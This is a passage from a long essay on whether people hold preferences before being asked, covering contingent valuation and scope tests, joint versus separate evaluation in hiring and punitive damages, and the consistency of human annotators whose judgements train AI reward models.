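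Neither way of asking about the birds meets these standards very well. The mall questionnaire gave shoppers little to compare its number with, and a form with all three numbers might distract them from everything else. It might be better to tell shoppers how many waterfowl die each year from other causes, then ask whether they care about individual birds, the survival of the species or the conduct of the pond owners, and only then ask how much they would pay.

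A code that also required offers to rise with the number of birds would assume that flat answers are badly made, which is the point in dispute. A code that required only good information and careful thought could accept a flat answer from someone who cares only about the species, and a steep one from someone who cares about each bird. It could reject careless answers of either kind, but it wouldn't determine whether or how steeply offers should rise with the number of birds.

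Some research has examined whether people can build preferences to such a standard. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes a procedure that teaches people how to make the judgements before they turn to their own problem. Two managers of oyster habitats tried it, which is too few to show much, but their answers appeared free of the tendency to overweight the most important attribute. That tendency had affected choices between the road safety programmes.

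A more basic worry is how much power the architect has. Payne's results with five programmes suggest that anyone who wants a low figure for the birds could get one by asking about something else first. The philosopher Douglas MacLean, whom Slovic discusses, saw the same problem in medicine. Doctors are supposed to inform patients and then respect their preferences, but if patients form those preferences while the doctor explains the options, the doctor is helping to create them. MacLean thinks doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, but he offers no simple rules for it.

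### Preferences that people discover

Plott explains inconsistent answers differently. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, he presents the discovered-preference hypothesis, which holds that people find out what they want through practice and reflection. Their first answers to an unfamiliar question may be confused, but their choices become more consistent with experience, feedback and something at stake. On this view, the shopper has a preference about numbers of birds, but she cannot discover it by answering a single question in a mall.

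Some results fit the view that there is no preference before the question well. At a card show, professional baseball card dealers were much less affected by the question's format than ordinary visitors were. Slovic reports that two teams of economists finally eliminated preference reversals in experimental markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, received feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency.

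However, consistency after training does not prove that the preference existed beforehand. Someone who loses money whenever her choices and prices disagree has a reason to make them agree, and she can do so by changing either one. A better test would start groups of people from different formats and give them all the same practice. The groups should settle on the same value if they already have a preference, but each might become perfectly consistent around a different value if they are building one. Among the students who priced unpleasant sounds, those who had started from 90 cents still asked for more at the end than those who had started from 10 cents, which suggests the second outcome. But they had only three rounds, which is hardly enough practice to refute Plott.

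The hypothesis also helps little with harms to others. A dealer who overpays for a bundle of cards finds out when he tries to sell it, but a shopper who pays for netting over waste-oil ponds never learns whether she paid too much, because the birds get the benefit. Even if people discover their preferences in markets, she has no comparable way to discover hers.

In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott admits that the theory of rational choice can fail direct tests, and says that economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much. That is a sensible reason to use the theory to predict how a market will behave, but it is no reason to think that a particular person has an undiscovered view about waterfowl.

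### The rational agent inside

Instead of giving people practice, an economist can treat their inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to calculate what they would have preferred if they had reasoned better. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise this approach, called preference purification, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker apply it to the case of a doctor who has to treat an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. They suggest fitting a model that includes common biases, such as giving extra weight to losses, and then setting the biases to zero.

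An economist could purify the shoppers' offers in the same way, by treating their low elasticity as a bias and replacing it with the correct value. But the doctor's method relies on expected utility theory to work out what an unbiased patient would choose. Economists have no similar theory for the birds, because standard economics is consistent with almost any elasticity between 0 and 1.

Infante and colleagues object to purification more generally. They argue that it pictures each person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts her choices. The economists who use this picture do not explain how the inner agent reasons or why her preferences would be consistent. In one experiment, students who owned a coffee mug asked for a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Ownership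 seems a poor reason to more than double a mug's value, but we cannot tell from this which figure is wrong.

They also imagine a man called SuperReasoner, who is just like an ordinary man called Joe except that he has perfect intelligence, memory, information and self-control. Joe's choice of food in a cafeteria depends partly on what is most prominent on the counter. SuperReasoner could also take the cream cake because it caught his eye, without getting any fact or inference wrong, so perfect reasoning doesn't guarantee that he would ignore its position.

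A shopper with SuperReasoner's abilities would know how many waterfowl die each year and would always keep in mind that 200,000 is a hundred times 2,000. If the evaluability hypothesis is right, this knowledge would probably make her offers depend more on the number of birds. It would not determine how much her offers should rise with that number, and the form of the question might still influence that.

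The criticism does not apply to every supposed mistake. Infante and colleagues accept that people who pay more than they need to for the same electricity are making a mistake, because anyone can rank the tariffs by price without asking what the customer thinks. The same goes for people who offered less for the larger set of dinnerware. But we have no comparable way to rank an elasticity of 0.1 against one of 0.5.

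*The Econ within or the Econ above* (Beck 2023) defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. Beck argues that structural rationality can explain the idea behind purification, so an economist can ask what would make someone's preferences coherent without claiming that a perfect reasoner inside her already holds the coherent version. This answers the psychological objection, but there may be many ways to become coherent. The woman who made three inconsistent offers for the birds could keep any one of them and adjust the other two.

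### Testing annotators for consistency

The same problem arises for annotators, the people whose judgements AI developers use as training data. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers have worked hard on combining these judgements without first asking whether they are preferences. The paper sorts annotators' responses into four categories.

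| Category | What lies behind the response | Information about the annotator's values | What a developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the annotator responds because the task requires it | None | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement built on the spot from whatever stands out | Some | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
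| Measurement artifact | A failure of the task, such as confusion or careless reading | None | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a fully settled one | Most | Train on it, and represent disagreement between people |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency to tell the categories apart. An annotator should give similar answers when she judges the same item at different times, when the wording changes but the meaning does not, and when the options appear in a different order. Her answers to different items about the same value should also fit together. The tests can miss differences in how annotators interpret a question. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and both can pass if each is consistent.

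Ghafouri and colleagues then looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, where people had scored material from 0 to 100. They picked out pairs of very similar items scored by the same person, and counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20 per cent) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36 per cent) in PluriHarms. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56 per cent of their pairs in PRISM and 37 per cent in PluriHarms. The PRISM median is presumably so much higher than the overall rate because annotators with many pairs were more consistent than those with few.

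In 44 of the PRISM cases, the annotator scored exactly the same exchange more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100, which the researchers called a non-attitude. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

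These proportions describe only cases that had already failed the test, so they do not mean that more than half of all annotations are non-attitudes. The classification also depends largely on what the exchange was about. A changing score for a greeting counts as a non-attitude because greetings give people little to have a preference about, while a changing score on a controversial topic counts as a constructed preference. The scores clearly changed, but the reasons given for the changes are the researchers' interpretation.

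In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues studied how changing the wording of a request to an AI system affected how harmful people rated it. In three pairs, the two requests meant the same thing. Annotators rated them within 15 points of each other in 71 per cent of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17 per cent. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In four other pairs, one request was more harmful, and in 8 per cent of cases annotators rated the less harmful one more than 15 points higher.

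Inconsistent annotators also tended to see less harm. Those in the more consistent half gave ratings 13.19 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average rating was −0.65. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of requests, which is a large effect. They write in the abstract that the same filtering shifts average ratings by over 13 points, but in their detailed results this figure is the gap between the two halves. If each half gave the same number of ratings, dropping one would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

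It is less clear that the new verdicts are better. An annotator who rates everything at 95 never contradicts herself by 15 points, so people who use only the top of the scale look consistent whether or not they are paying attention. This could explain part of the correlation between consistency and high ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward models trained on such data.

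### Failing to notice a swapped choice

PRISM and PluriHarms scores are ratings, but comparisons may be no more settled. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) gave 50 people a standard annotation task, picking the better of two AI responses shown side by side. They then explained their choice on a separate page. In four trials per person, this page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed 9 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and had earlier found it at a similar rate when people chose between photographs of faces.

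Many participants defended the response they had rejected. One picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet. Other participants gave reasons that matched their original choice, so they apparently remembered something of it but did not report the swap.

Participants may still have had a preference when they chose. The page did not show the two responses together again, so a participant could have forgotten which text they had preferred a minute earlier. The texts were also unfamiliar, and participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, so their preferences were probably weak to begin with. People might notice the error more quickly if they were told they had preferred a response that would harm 5,000 people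 to one that would harm 50, but Wu did not test this.

The swaps did not corrupt any training data either, because the participants had already made their choices. In a separate experiment on corruption, Wu reversed labels at random before training two reward models. Reversing 16 per cent of the labels for one model and 33 per cent for the other halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses, but changed the models' accuracy much less. Reversing 30 per cent did far more damage when the affected pairs were close calls. If annotators construct their preferences mainly when two responses are hard to tell apart, unstable answers will tend to occur in the pairs where they do the most harm.

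### When both formats pass

Suppose an annotator gives harms to 50 and to 5,000 people nearly the same score when she sees each alone, but scores the second much higher when she sees both together. A month later she repeats the tasks with slightly different wording and gives the same answers. Her answers within each format are stable over time and across the change in wording, but they still differ between the two formats.

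Payne describes an answer as a mixture of stable values, the influence of the task and random error. For the elasticity of her answers, this can be written as:

b = β + c + e

Here b is the elasticity a researcher observes, β is the elasticity the respondent had before anyone asked, c is what the format adds or takes away, and e is random error. If she answers again in the same format, only e can change, so a retest measures only random error. If she answers in a different format, the change in b also includes the difference between the two values of c. Neither comparison reveals β, because β is the same in both answers and cancels out.

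Suppose her elasticity is always 0.05 when she sees one harm and 0.60 when she sees both (invented figures). The following explanations all fit her answers equally well.

| Elasticity before the question (β) | Effect of seeing one harm | Effect of seeing both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | +0.55 |
| 0.60 | −0.55 | 0 |
| 0.30 | −0.25 | +0.30 |
| None | She builds an elasticity of 0.05 | She builds an elasticity of 0.60 |

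The last row is the strong form of the constructed-preference view. Like the others, it predicts stable answers, because someone who builds her answer from the same materials in the same way will usually get the same result. Stability is therefore evidence that an answer isn't random, but not that it existed before the question.

Ghafouri and colleagues might classify her answers as constructed, since they change with how she is asked, and recommend a better question. But her answers would also change if she had a settled preference that one of the formats distorted, so the classification does not establish that she had no preference before the question. The developer would still need to know which format to improve.

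The tests are more useful when only one format is stable. If a rater's scores for single harms changed from month to month but her comparisons did not, a developer would have some reason to rely on the comparisons. However, a rater who gives every serious harm a score of 95 would also pass the retest, because she ignores the size of the harm.

Her other answers could help if they fit one format much better than the other. She might say, for instance, that ambulances should always go to the larger accident first. But that answer also compares two accidents, so someone who distrusts comparisons will not accept it as independent evidence.

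## The case that the right format depends on what the answer is for

An annotator whose answers barely change with the size of the harm in one format, but change sharply in the other, has a problem only if both sets of answers are used for the same purpose. In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that neither separate nor joint evaluation is reliable, and that the right one depends on the goal of the task. He repeats the argument in *Deciding Inconsistently* (2023), a chapter of his book *Decisions about Decisions*.

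One of his examples concerns two candidates for Congress. The first would create 5,000 jobs but has been convicted of a minor crime. The second would create 1,000 jobs and has no convictions. People who judged the candidates separately rated the second more favourably, while people who saw both preferred the first. A voter who sees only one candidate understands what a conviction means but may not know whether 1,000 jobs is a lot.

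Sunstein, in a paper quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, sees a different danger in each format. People who evaluate one option separately may ignore something important because they cannot judge it, while people who evaluate two jointly may give something unimportant too much weight because the contrast is so easy to see. Which danger is worse depends on what they want to know. Suppose a voter has two candidates, and the one who would bring 4,000 more jobs to her district has a criminal conviction. If she wants more jobs in her district, she should see both candidates together. If she wants to know whether she can trust a candidate, the difference in jobs may distract her from the conviction.

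Both formats also allow manipulation. If people will see a product by itself, the seller can advertise a good feature that anyone can judge, such as an intact cover, and state a bad one as a figure that means nothing to most buyers. If people will see it beside a rival, the seller can stress a difference that is easy to see but hardly matters, such as the number of colours on a screen.

In the earlier example of two bird conservation programmes, people gave the number of birds a weight of 0.2 when they saw one programme and 0.7 when they saw both. Separate evaluation comes closer if the right weight for the purpose is 0.3, and joint evaluation comes closer if it is 0.6. But anyone who knew the right weight could apply it directly without choosing a format. Sunstein's advice is therefore most useful when people can find out which format works better without knowing the weight, for instance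 by checking their judgements against what happens later.

### Living with one option

Such a check is possible when a person chooses something and then lives with it. People who compare options can exaggerate how much a difference between them will affect their happiness, an error called distinction bias. Separate evaluation is closer to their later situation, when they will have only the option they chose. Most people who compare the distortion ratings of two CD changers do not know whether they would hear the difference, and at home they will hear only one machine.

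But some differences matter even if the person never notices them. A tenant who views one flat may not know whether $1,800 a year is a lot to pay for heating, but she will still have to pay it, and a flat that cost half as much to heat would save her $900 a year. Comparing flats would help her see this difference, even though she will live in only one of them. So separate evaluation is a better guide to how an option will feel than to all its effects on her.

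### Choosing the better worker

Hiring has a clearer standard, because an employer can see how well people do the job. Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2012), in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, tested whether comparing candidates makes employers rely less on gender. Students acting as employees did two rounds of either adding up two-digit numbers or finding words in a grid of letters. Other students, acting as employers, saw an employee's gender and first-round score. They could hire that person or take someone at random from the pool, and they earned $1 for each correct answer their employee had given in the second round.

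Employers knew that the average first-round score was 10. Every employee they saw had scored either 10 or 9. Some employers saw one employee, and others saw a man and a woman with different scores. These are the shares of employers who hired the lower-scoring man and the higher-scoring woman for the number task:

| | One employee in view | Both in view |
|---|---|---|
| Man who scored 9 | 65% | 3% |
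| Woman who scored 10 | 44% | 57% |

The columns are not directly comparable, because an employer choosing at random would hire a given person half the time when shown one employee but only a third of the time when shown two. Even so, the order reversed. Across both tasks, about 51 per cent of employers who saw only a below-average scorer hired that person, compared with about 8 per cent of those who saw two employees.

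The employers had good reason to go by the scores. In the number task, each extra correct answer in the first round was associated with about 0.85 more in the second, while gender did not significantly predict second-round performance in either task. In a further experiment, employers saw one employee at a time and already knew the second-round score that their pay depended on. They hired men and women at similar rates. This suggests that the employers in the main experiment had mistaken beliefs about who would do well, rather than simply being averse to hiring women for number work or men for word puzzles.

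There is strong evidence that comparing candidates made employers pay more attention to scores, but weaker evidence that it made them pay less attention to gender. The second effect was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and it lost significance when the statistical model also let the influence of scores vary with the format. Harvard Kennedy School's *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, a summary of the study, says that the gender gap disappeared in joint evaluation. That is true of these pairs, but the man and the woman never had the same score, so the experiment does not show whether gender would have influenced employers' choices between candidates with equal scores.

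Companies often compare applicants for junior jobs but consider promotions one person at a time. Bohnet and colleagues recommend comparing candidates for promotion too, whenever possible. This makes sense if the candidates differ most noticeably in how well they work, as they did in their experiment. Real candidates also differ in other ways, such as how famous their universities are, and comparing them could make those differences count for more.

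### Punishing one company at a time

Nothing that happens later shows whether a punishment was the right size, so Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001), in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, ask whether judgements that seem sensible one at a time still seem sensible together. They claim that people who judge cases in isolation produce a pattern of outcomes that they would reject if they saw it whole.

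Their experiment involved 1,035 residents of Travis County, Texas, who were eligible for jury service. Each of three pairs of cases matched a physical injury with a financial loss. In one pair, the first case was about a child who went to hospital after a safety cap failed, and the second was about a company that sold repainted cars as new. Participants were to assume the company, which made about $150 million a year, already owed the victim $500,000 in compensation. They judged one case by itself. Then they read the other, said whether it deserved more, less or the same punishment, and judged it on the same scale. About a third used a rating from 0 to 8, and the rest named a sum in punitive damages, which a company pays on top of compensation.

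For the three injury cases, the median award averaged $1 million when people judged the injury first, by itself, and $2.25 million when they judged it after a financial case. Awards in the financial cases did not change significantly. The ratings followed the same pattern, as did answers about public causes, which favored human health more when people compared threats to it with threats to the environment.

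Sunstein and colleagues explain both this shift and the earlier answers about coral reefs and cancer by people's habit of comparing a single case with others of its kind. They expect judgements within one category to stay in the same order, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people would punish a company more for injuring 5,000 people than for injuring 50. It also does not show that participants would reject the overall pattern of awards. Participants changed individual awards after a comparison, but nobody showed them all the awards and asked what they thought.

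Judgements made by comparing cases still deserve more weight in punishment than in shopping, because courts are supposed to treat similar wrongs similarly. Sunstein and colleagues take it as self-evident that incoherent punishments are unjust. The fact that each jury's award looked reasonable by itself doesn't justify making one company pay more for repainting cars than another pays for injuring a child.

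Real trials offer some support. In *Reconciling experimental incoherence with real-world coherence in punitive damages*, Eisenberg, Rachlinski and Wells reasoned that judges see many kinds of case, whereas a jury sees one. If comparison matters, judges should be harsher than juries on companies that injure people. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues reported in a 2002 reply, *Is Incoherence Outrageous?*, that juries' punitive awards were about as large relative to compensation whether or not anyone had suffered a bodily injury, while judges' were much larger in injury cases. But they knew of no direct evidence that judges spontaneously compare cases from different categories, and judges and juries may also hear different kinds of case.

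Fines set by Congress have a similar problem. When Sunstein and colleagues wrote, the maximum fine for a serious breach of workplace safety rules was $7,000, while the maximum for illegally importing a wild bird was $25,000. Within each area of law, worse offences generally carried higher fines. Sunstein and colleagues doubt that the public would approve of the fines if it compared the two areas.

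Coglianese (2002), in *Bounded Evaluation*, objects that policies which look incoherent in one respect may make sense once other purposes come into view. Enforcement is one thing that could make a difference. If half of the employers who break safety rules pay the maximum fine but only a tenth of bird importers do (invented figures), the expected fines are:

0.5 × $7,000 = $3,500 for the employer

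0.1 × $25,000 = $2,500 for the importer

Taking all these factors into account removes the apparent anomaly. Sunstein and colleagues accept the general point but find it implausible that anyone did so when setting the fines. Coglianese's objection also applies to comparisons in experiments, because putting two cases side by side makes some differences obvious and leaves others out.

For some purposes, neither format will do. Suppose the goal is deterrence, and that a company which causes harm H has to pay for it only with probability p. To make the company bear the full expected cost, a court that catches it should charge:

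total payment = H / p

If the goal is deterrence, the harm is $500,000 and one company in four has to pay, the total should be $2 million, of which $1.5 million is punitive. Sunstein and colleagues report that the chance of detection hardly affects people's sense of a just punishment, so people are unlikely to reach the right figure whether they are asked about one case or two. In their reply, they say it makes little sense to rely on juries for deterrence.

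Sunstein and colleagues also concede that a coherent system can be thoroughly unjust, and they would tolerate some incoherence to avoid such a system. Kelman goes further in *Problematic perhaps, but not irrational*, suggesting that people often judge better without a wider view. Sunstein and colleagues agree that this is sometimes true. For instance, a parent deciding how to respond to a child's lie will probably not decide better by thinking about fraud.

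### Seeing every case at once

Seeing two cases together gives only a slightly wider view than seeing one. Sunstein thinks that what he calls global evaluation would be much better in the right circumstances, though it is often not feasible. The term suggests judging an option against all the relevant alternatives, considering everything that matters about them. People would then compare the candidate who would create 1,000 jobs with many other candidates, including what each proposes to do about every other issue.

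The earlier work on juries shows some of the obstacles. Nobody could show jurors every case from every category. Any small selection would be arbitrary, and whoever made it could push awards up or down by choosing which cases to include. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, since n cases make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 4,950 pairs for 100 cases. People may also disagree about how to rank the cases. Justice Stephen Breyer once asked why the commission that wrote federal sentencing guidelines had not rationalised them, and his own short answer was "We couldn't."

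An explicit rule can cover many cases without anyone having to consider them together. The Texas Parks and Wildlife Department used one to price animals that people had illegally killed or injured. It scored each species from 0 to 3 on eight criteria, including scarcity and value for recreation, added up the scores, multiplied the total by a factor of between 1 and 1.5 for public demand, and converted the result into dollars. A whooping crane came to $7,100.50 and a brown pelican to $2,850.50. Sunstein and colleagues like the rule's transparency, although they admit that some of the values seem arbitrary. If the department charges the listed price for each animal, the total is proportional to the number killed, so the rule has a scope elasticity of 1. That elasticity results from the choice to price animals individually, not from a judgement that 100 dead pelicans are 100 times as bad as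 one.

### An AI system that answers one user at a time

On Sunstein's view, an AI system might need judgements from different formats for different work. Suppose the system helps a health agency divide its inspectors between a leak that threatens 50 people and one that threatens 5,000. The agency has to compare the two, so judgements people made when they saw harms side by side seem appropriate. Now suppose a user writes that oil has killed the ducks on a village pond and asks how bad this is. She has mentioned only one harm and would probably not want to hear that it is trivial beside a tanker spill, so judgements of single harms look like a better guide to what she is asking.

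However, the system will answer a great many users, and if it follows the same policy each time, its answers imply a trade-off between harms even though no user ever asks about two. Suppose that it refuses a request when

probability of harm × severity score > 0.8

and that its severity scores come from people who judged one harm at a time. They gave 8.0 to a harm to 50 people and 8.4 to a harm to 5,000. (These figures are invented.) The policy then treats these two requests as equally dangerous:

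| | Probability of harm | Severity score | Product | Expected number of victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to 50 people | 10.5% | 8.0 | 0.84 | 5.25 |
| Harm to 5,000 people | 10% | 8.4 | 0.84 | 500 |

In this policy, an expected victim of the smaller harm counts about 95 times as much as an expected victim of the larger one. None of the people who supplied the scores agreed to that. They are like jurors, who each judge one company while the courts as a whole produce a pattern of awards. Sunstein's own work on punishment is therefore a good reason not to assume that a question about one harm needs only a separate judgement.

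A supporter of matching format to use can respond that the format should depend on whether the answer helps to decide how much risk to accept or how to divide something scarce, such as an inspector's time. Sympathy for the user with the dead ducks takes nothing away from anyone else, so the system can call both spills terrible without contradiction. Its refusals and warnings involve trade-offs, and judgements of single harms are a poor basis for them unless someone has checked what those judgements imply together. A single severity score would be a bad way to control both the tone of a reply and the decision to refuse, because the two need different information.

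If separate evaluation predicts experience better, that is a reason to prefer it for harms to others only when the question is how bad the harm is for one person. Each of 5,000 people who fall ill from a leak experiences her own illness without comparing it with another. Someone who compares a ten-day illness with a twelve-day one may well exaggerate how different they would feel, though a person who has had the illness would be a better judge than someone answering in either format. But no victim experiences the total number of victims, so an onlooker's answer that hardly changes with that number does not predict anything a victim will feel.

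A developer can therefore use separate judgements to measure how badly each person suffers, and count the people. Combining the two is harder. Multiplying them gives an answer proportional to the number of people, which Taurek would reject because he denies that separate people's losses add up to a larger loss. A developer who says that the answer's use should determine the question's format still has to decide whether that use requires adding up harms to different people.

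The developer is also less likely than an employer or a tenant to find out that the choice was wrong. An employer who hires badly earns less, and a tenant learns what her flat costs to heat. Annotators who judge the leaks, separately or together, usually won't be harmed by either leak, and the people who fall ill have no say in which format the developer used.

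## Does comparison inform people or press them to be consistent?

Comparing two leaks side by side may inform raters, or it may only press them to be consistent. How far a developer should trust their judgements depends partly on which it does. A rater who sees that one leak harms 50 people and another harms 5,000 has some way to tell that 5,000 is a lot. But a rater who has just scored the smaller leak at 80 out of 100 can see that giving the larger one 80 too would look odd, so she may write 90 without having learned anything about either leak.

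Economists have argued about this question for decades, because governments and courts use surveys to put a price on damage to nature. Much of their evidence comes from scope tests. A scope test is external if each person judges one amount and internal if the same person judges several. *Non-Financial Losses Incurred by a Traffic Accident Perpetrator* applies both kinds to a survey about devices that would cut a 1-in-200,000 risk of an accident by 50 or 90 per cent.

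Carson reports that people almost always pass internal tests, in which each person values several amounts. Critics attribute this to a wish to look consistent. They argue that respondents assume more is better and costs more, so they raise their offers each time without thinking much about the amounts.

Carson replies with a survey about Mono Lake in California, where people valued three possible rises in the water level. They valued a moderate rise more than a small one, but valued the largest rise, which would have toppled many of the lake's famous mineral towers, much less than either. So they were not simply assuming that more water is better. But they had learned from the survey about a new kind of damage at the highest level. When only a death toll changes, everyone knows which way a consistent answer should move, and the Mono Lake result doesn't rule out that people change their answers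 only to be consistent.

Internal tests are also easier to pass for a purely statistical reason. People differ a great deal in how much they will offer for anything, and these differences largely cancel out when a researcher compares each person with herself. Suppose that n people give each answer, that offers have a standard deviation of σ, and that two offers from one person have a correlation of r. The standard error of the difference between the average offers is then:

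external test: σ × √(2/n)

internal test: σ × √(2(1 − r)/n)

With σ = $100, n = 280 and r = 0.9 (invented figures), the standard error is about $8.50 for an external test and $2.70 for an internal one. If the true difference were $10, the external test would usually miss it and the internal test would nearly always find it. So a good that passes one test and fails the other does not prove that people were pressed to be consistent.

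The size of the gap between prices for different amounts is more informative than its statistical significance, because a larger sample makes a gap easier to detect but does not widen it. In the experiments with household goods and unpleasant noises, the gaps were wider when the same person priced every amount, so comparison seems to increase sensitivity. These studies do not show how much of the increase comes from information and how much from pressure to be consistent.

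### Oil companies, governments and a panel

Most of the early research had a sponsor with money at stake. Exxon paid for the bird survey and several other tests, and presented such research at a conference in Washington in April 1992. The State of Alaska paid for a survey on the value of preventing another spill. Also in 1992, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a US government agency, appointed a panel to judge whether such surveys could measure what people would pay for places they may never visit. Two Nobel laureates in economics, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, chaired the panel.

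The panel reported in January 1993. *Was the NOAA Panel Correct about Contingent Valuation?* (Carson, Hanemann and colleagues, 1996) quotes the panel's list of faults that would make a survey's findings unreliable, including "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult". The panel also concluded that surveys without these faults could be reliable enough for a court to use as a starting point in assessing damages.

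Diamond and Hausman argued in 1994 that contingent valuation had failed such tests. They called insensitivity to scope the method's main anomaly and thought it usually arises because people have no preference about the good and do not consider their budgets. The only quantitative tests they knew of were Kahneman's and Exxon's, and they complained that the method's defenders had not tested their own surveys.

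Carson responded with a list of 31 studies in which separate groups gave significantly different values for different amounts of a good. In 19 of them, much of the value was thought to come from people who would never use the good. If these results hold up, sensitivity to scope does not depend on people having an earlier answer to match, because the comparisons are between different people.

The list is somewhat weaker than its length suggests. Carson counted a study if any of its tests rejected insensitivity at the 10 per cent level, and some studies made several comparisons. If people were completely insensitive, a study with five independent comparisons would still have a 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 per cent chance of at least one such rejection. Chance can't explain the whole list, since many of the results were significant at the 0.1 per cent level. But in one listed study, people valued preserving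 all of Kentucky's horse farms less than preserving 75 per cent of them, perhaps because they did not believe anyone could save them all.

Two of the 31 are Exxon-funded studies that their own researchers had reported as failures. One asked what people would pay to protect wilderness areas of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres. Diamond and his colleagues used a test that ignored which areas were larger and found no significant difference between the offers (p = 0.42). Carson and Nicholas Flores fitted a straight line to the same offers and found that they rose with acreage (p = 0.01). Their test is better because the theory predicts a direction. But a line with offers exactly proportional to acreage, at about $42 per million acres, fitted nearly as well. Noisy offers for areas that differ by less than a factor of two can look flat or proportional depending on the test.

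Heberlein and colleagues adapted Carson's list in 2001 and counted these two studies as failures. Of the 22 studies they included, 16 passed, 4 failed and 2 had mixed results. In their own survey, average offers rose with scope for two of the four goods. People can be sensitive to scope even when they see only one amount, but insensitivity is common enough that nobody should assume a survey has avoided it.

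Carson also attributes many failures to poor design. One survey about toxic chemicals in fish showed no difference between a full and a partial information programme until its designer rewrote it to be easier to understand. This fits the view that people care about the amount but need help to judge it. It also means that some surveys passed the test only after revision, and a designer who keeps revising a survey until it passes will eventually succeed, whatever people prefer.

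### When is a response large enough?

Carson and colleagues describe their survey as the first to follow the panel's guidelines and include a formal scope test. NOAA paid for it as part of its case over DDT and PCB pollution off southern California. Interviewers visited people at home and asked whether they would vote for a one-time tax of between $10 and $215. In the larger version, given to 1,857 people, the tax would speed up the recovery of four species by 45 years, and in the smaller version, given to 953, it would speed up the recovery of two species by 10 years.

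People were willing to pay less for the smaller plan, so the survey passed. But the larger plan covered bald eagles, peregrine falcons and two kinds of fish, while the smaller one covered only the fish. Respondents may have been willing to pay more because they like eagles, whatever they thought about the number of species or years. The result is good evidence that people listened to the description but weak evidence that they respond to magnitude itself.

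The panel had asked for an *adequate* response, and passing a scope test shows only that there is some response. In 2012, William Desvousges, who had led the bird survey, proposed criteria for adequacy with Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train. They found that nearly all earlier studies lacked the data needed to apply these criteria. The one exception they identified was a 2009 survey by David Chapman and others, and they judged its response inadequate. In *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016), Chapman, Bishop and colleagues replied that the critics had misread the scenarios and that the criteria could not be applied to this survey either. If they are right, there were hardly any data for settling the dispute over adequacy.

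An adding-up test, which Diamond and Hausman had recommended, offers one way to decide how large the response should be. One group values part of a good, another group values the rest on the assumption that it already has the part, and a third values the whole. If people's budgets hardly matter, then:

value of the whole = value of the part + value of the rest, given the part

Suppose people offer $80 for the part and $60 for the rest, but only $90 for the whole. With enough respondents, these answers would pass a scope test, because $90 is more than $80, but they would fail the adding-up test by $50. No question asks respondents to compare their own answers, so they cannot pass by trying to be consistent. Carson objects that tests like this, which predict the size of the difference, need strong assumptions about people's preferences that the goods in these surveys are unlikely to meet.

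Desvousges, Mathews and Train reported in 2015 that the values in one survey did not add up. Whitehead (2024), in *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*, doubts that their data were good enough to show this. The 2015 study estimated a key value at $434, with a confidence interval from $234 to $2,062. Chapman's survey, which Desvousges, Mathews and Train said they had copied, gave $279, with an interval from $245 to $328. Whitehead admits a statistical error in an earlier comment on their paper, but maintains in *They doth protest too much, methinks* (2024) that correcting it leaves his conclusions unchanged.

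Whitehead was reviewing a 2017 book, edited by Daniel McFadden and Train, that BP funded after its Deepwater Horizon oil spill. He had worked for the State of Florida on a survey to support the state's claim against BP. One chapter suggests elasticities of 0.2 and 0.5 as possible thresholds for an adequate response, and Whitehead sees no objective reason for either figure.

The same chapter leaves out internal tests because respondents may only be trying to be consistent. Whitehead grants that this may be true, but says economists do not care very much, since every choice experiment amounts to an internal test. That accurately describes what economists do but does not justify it. His better point is that the book is inconsistent, because McFadden argues in another chapter that people need repeated questions to learn what they want. If McFadden is right, there is less reason to discard the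 answers as mere attempts to be consistent.

Hausman had not changed his mind in the meantime. According to the OECD, he called contingent valuation "hopeless" in 2012.

### Telling people everything before they answer

One way to separate the effect of information from the pressure to be consistent is to vary when people learn about the options. Economists call the goods that a respondent believes she will be able to buy during a survey her visible choice set. If she learns about each good only when its question comes up, this set grows as she goes along, and by the time she learns about the last good she has already committed to answers about the others. If she hears about all the goods at the start, she has the same information before she answers any question.

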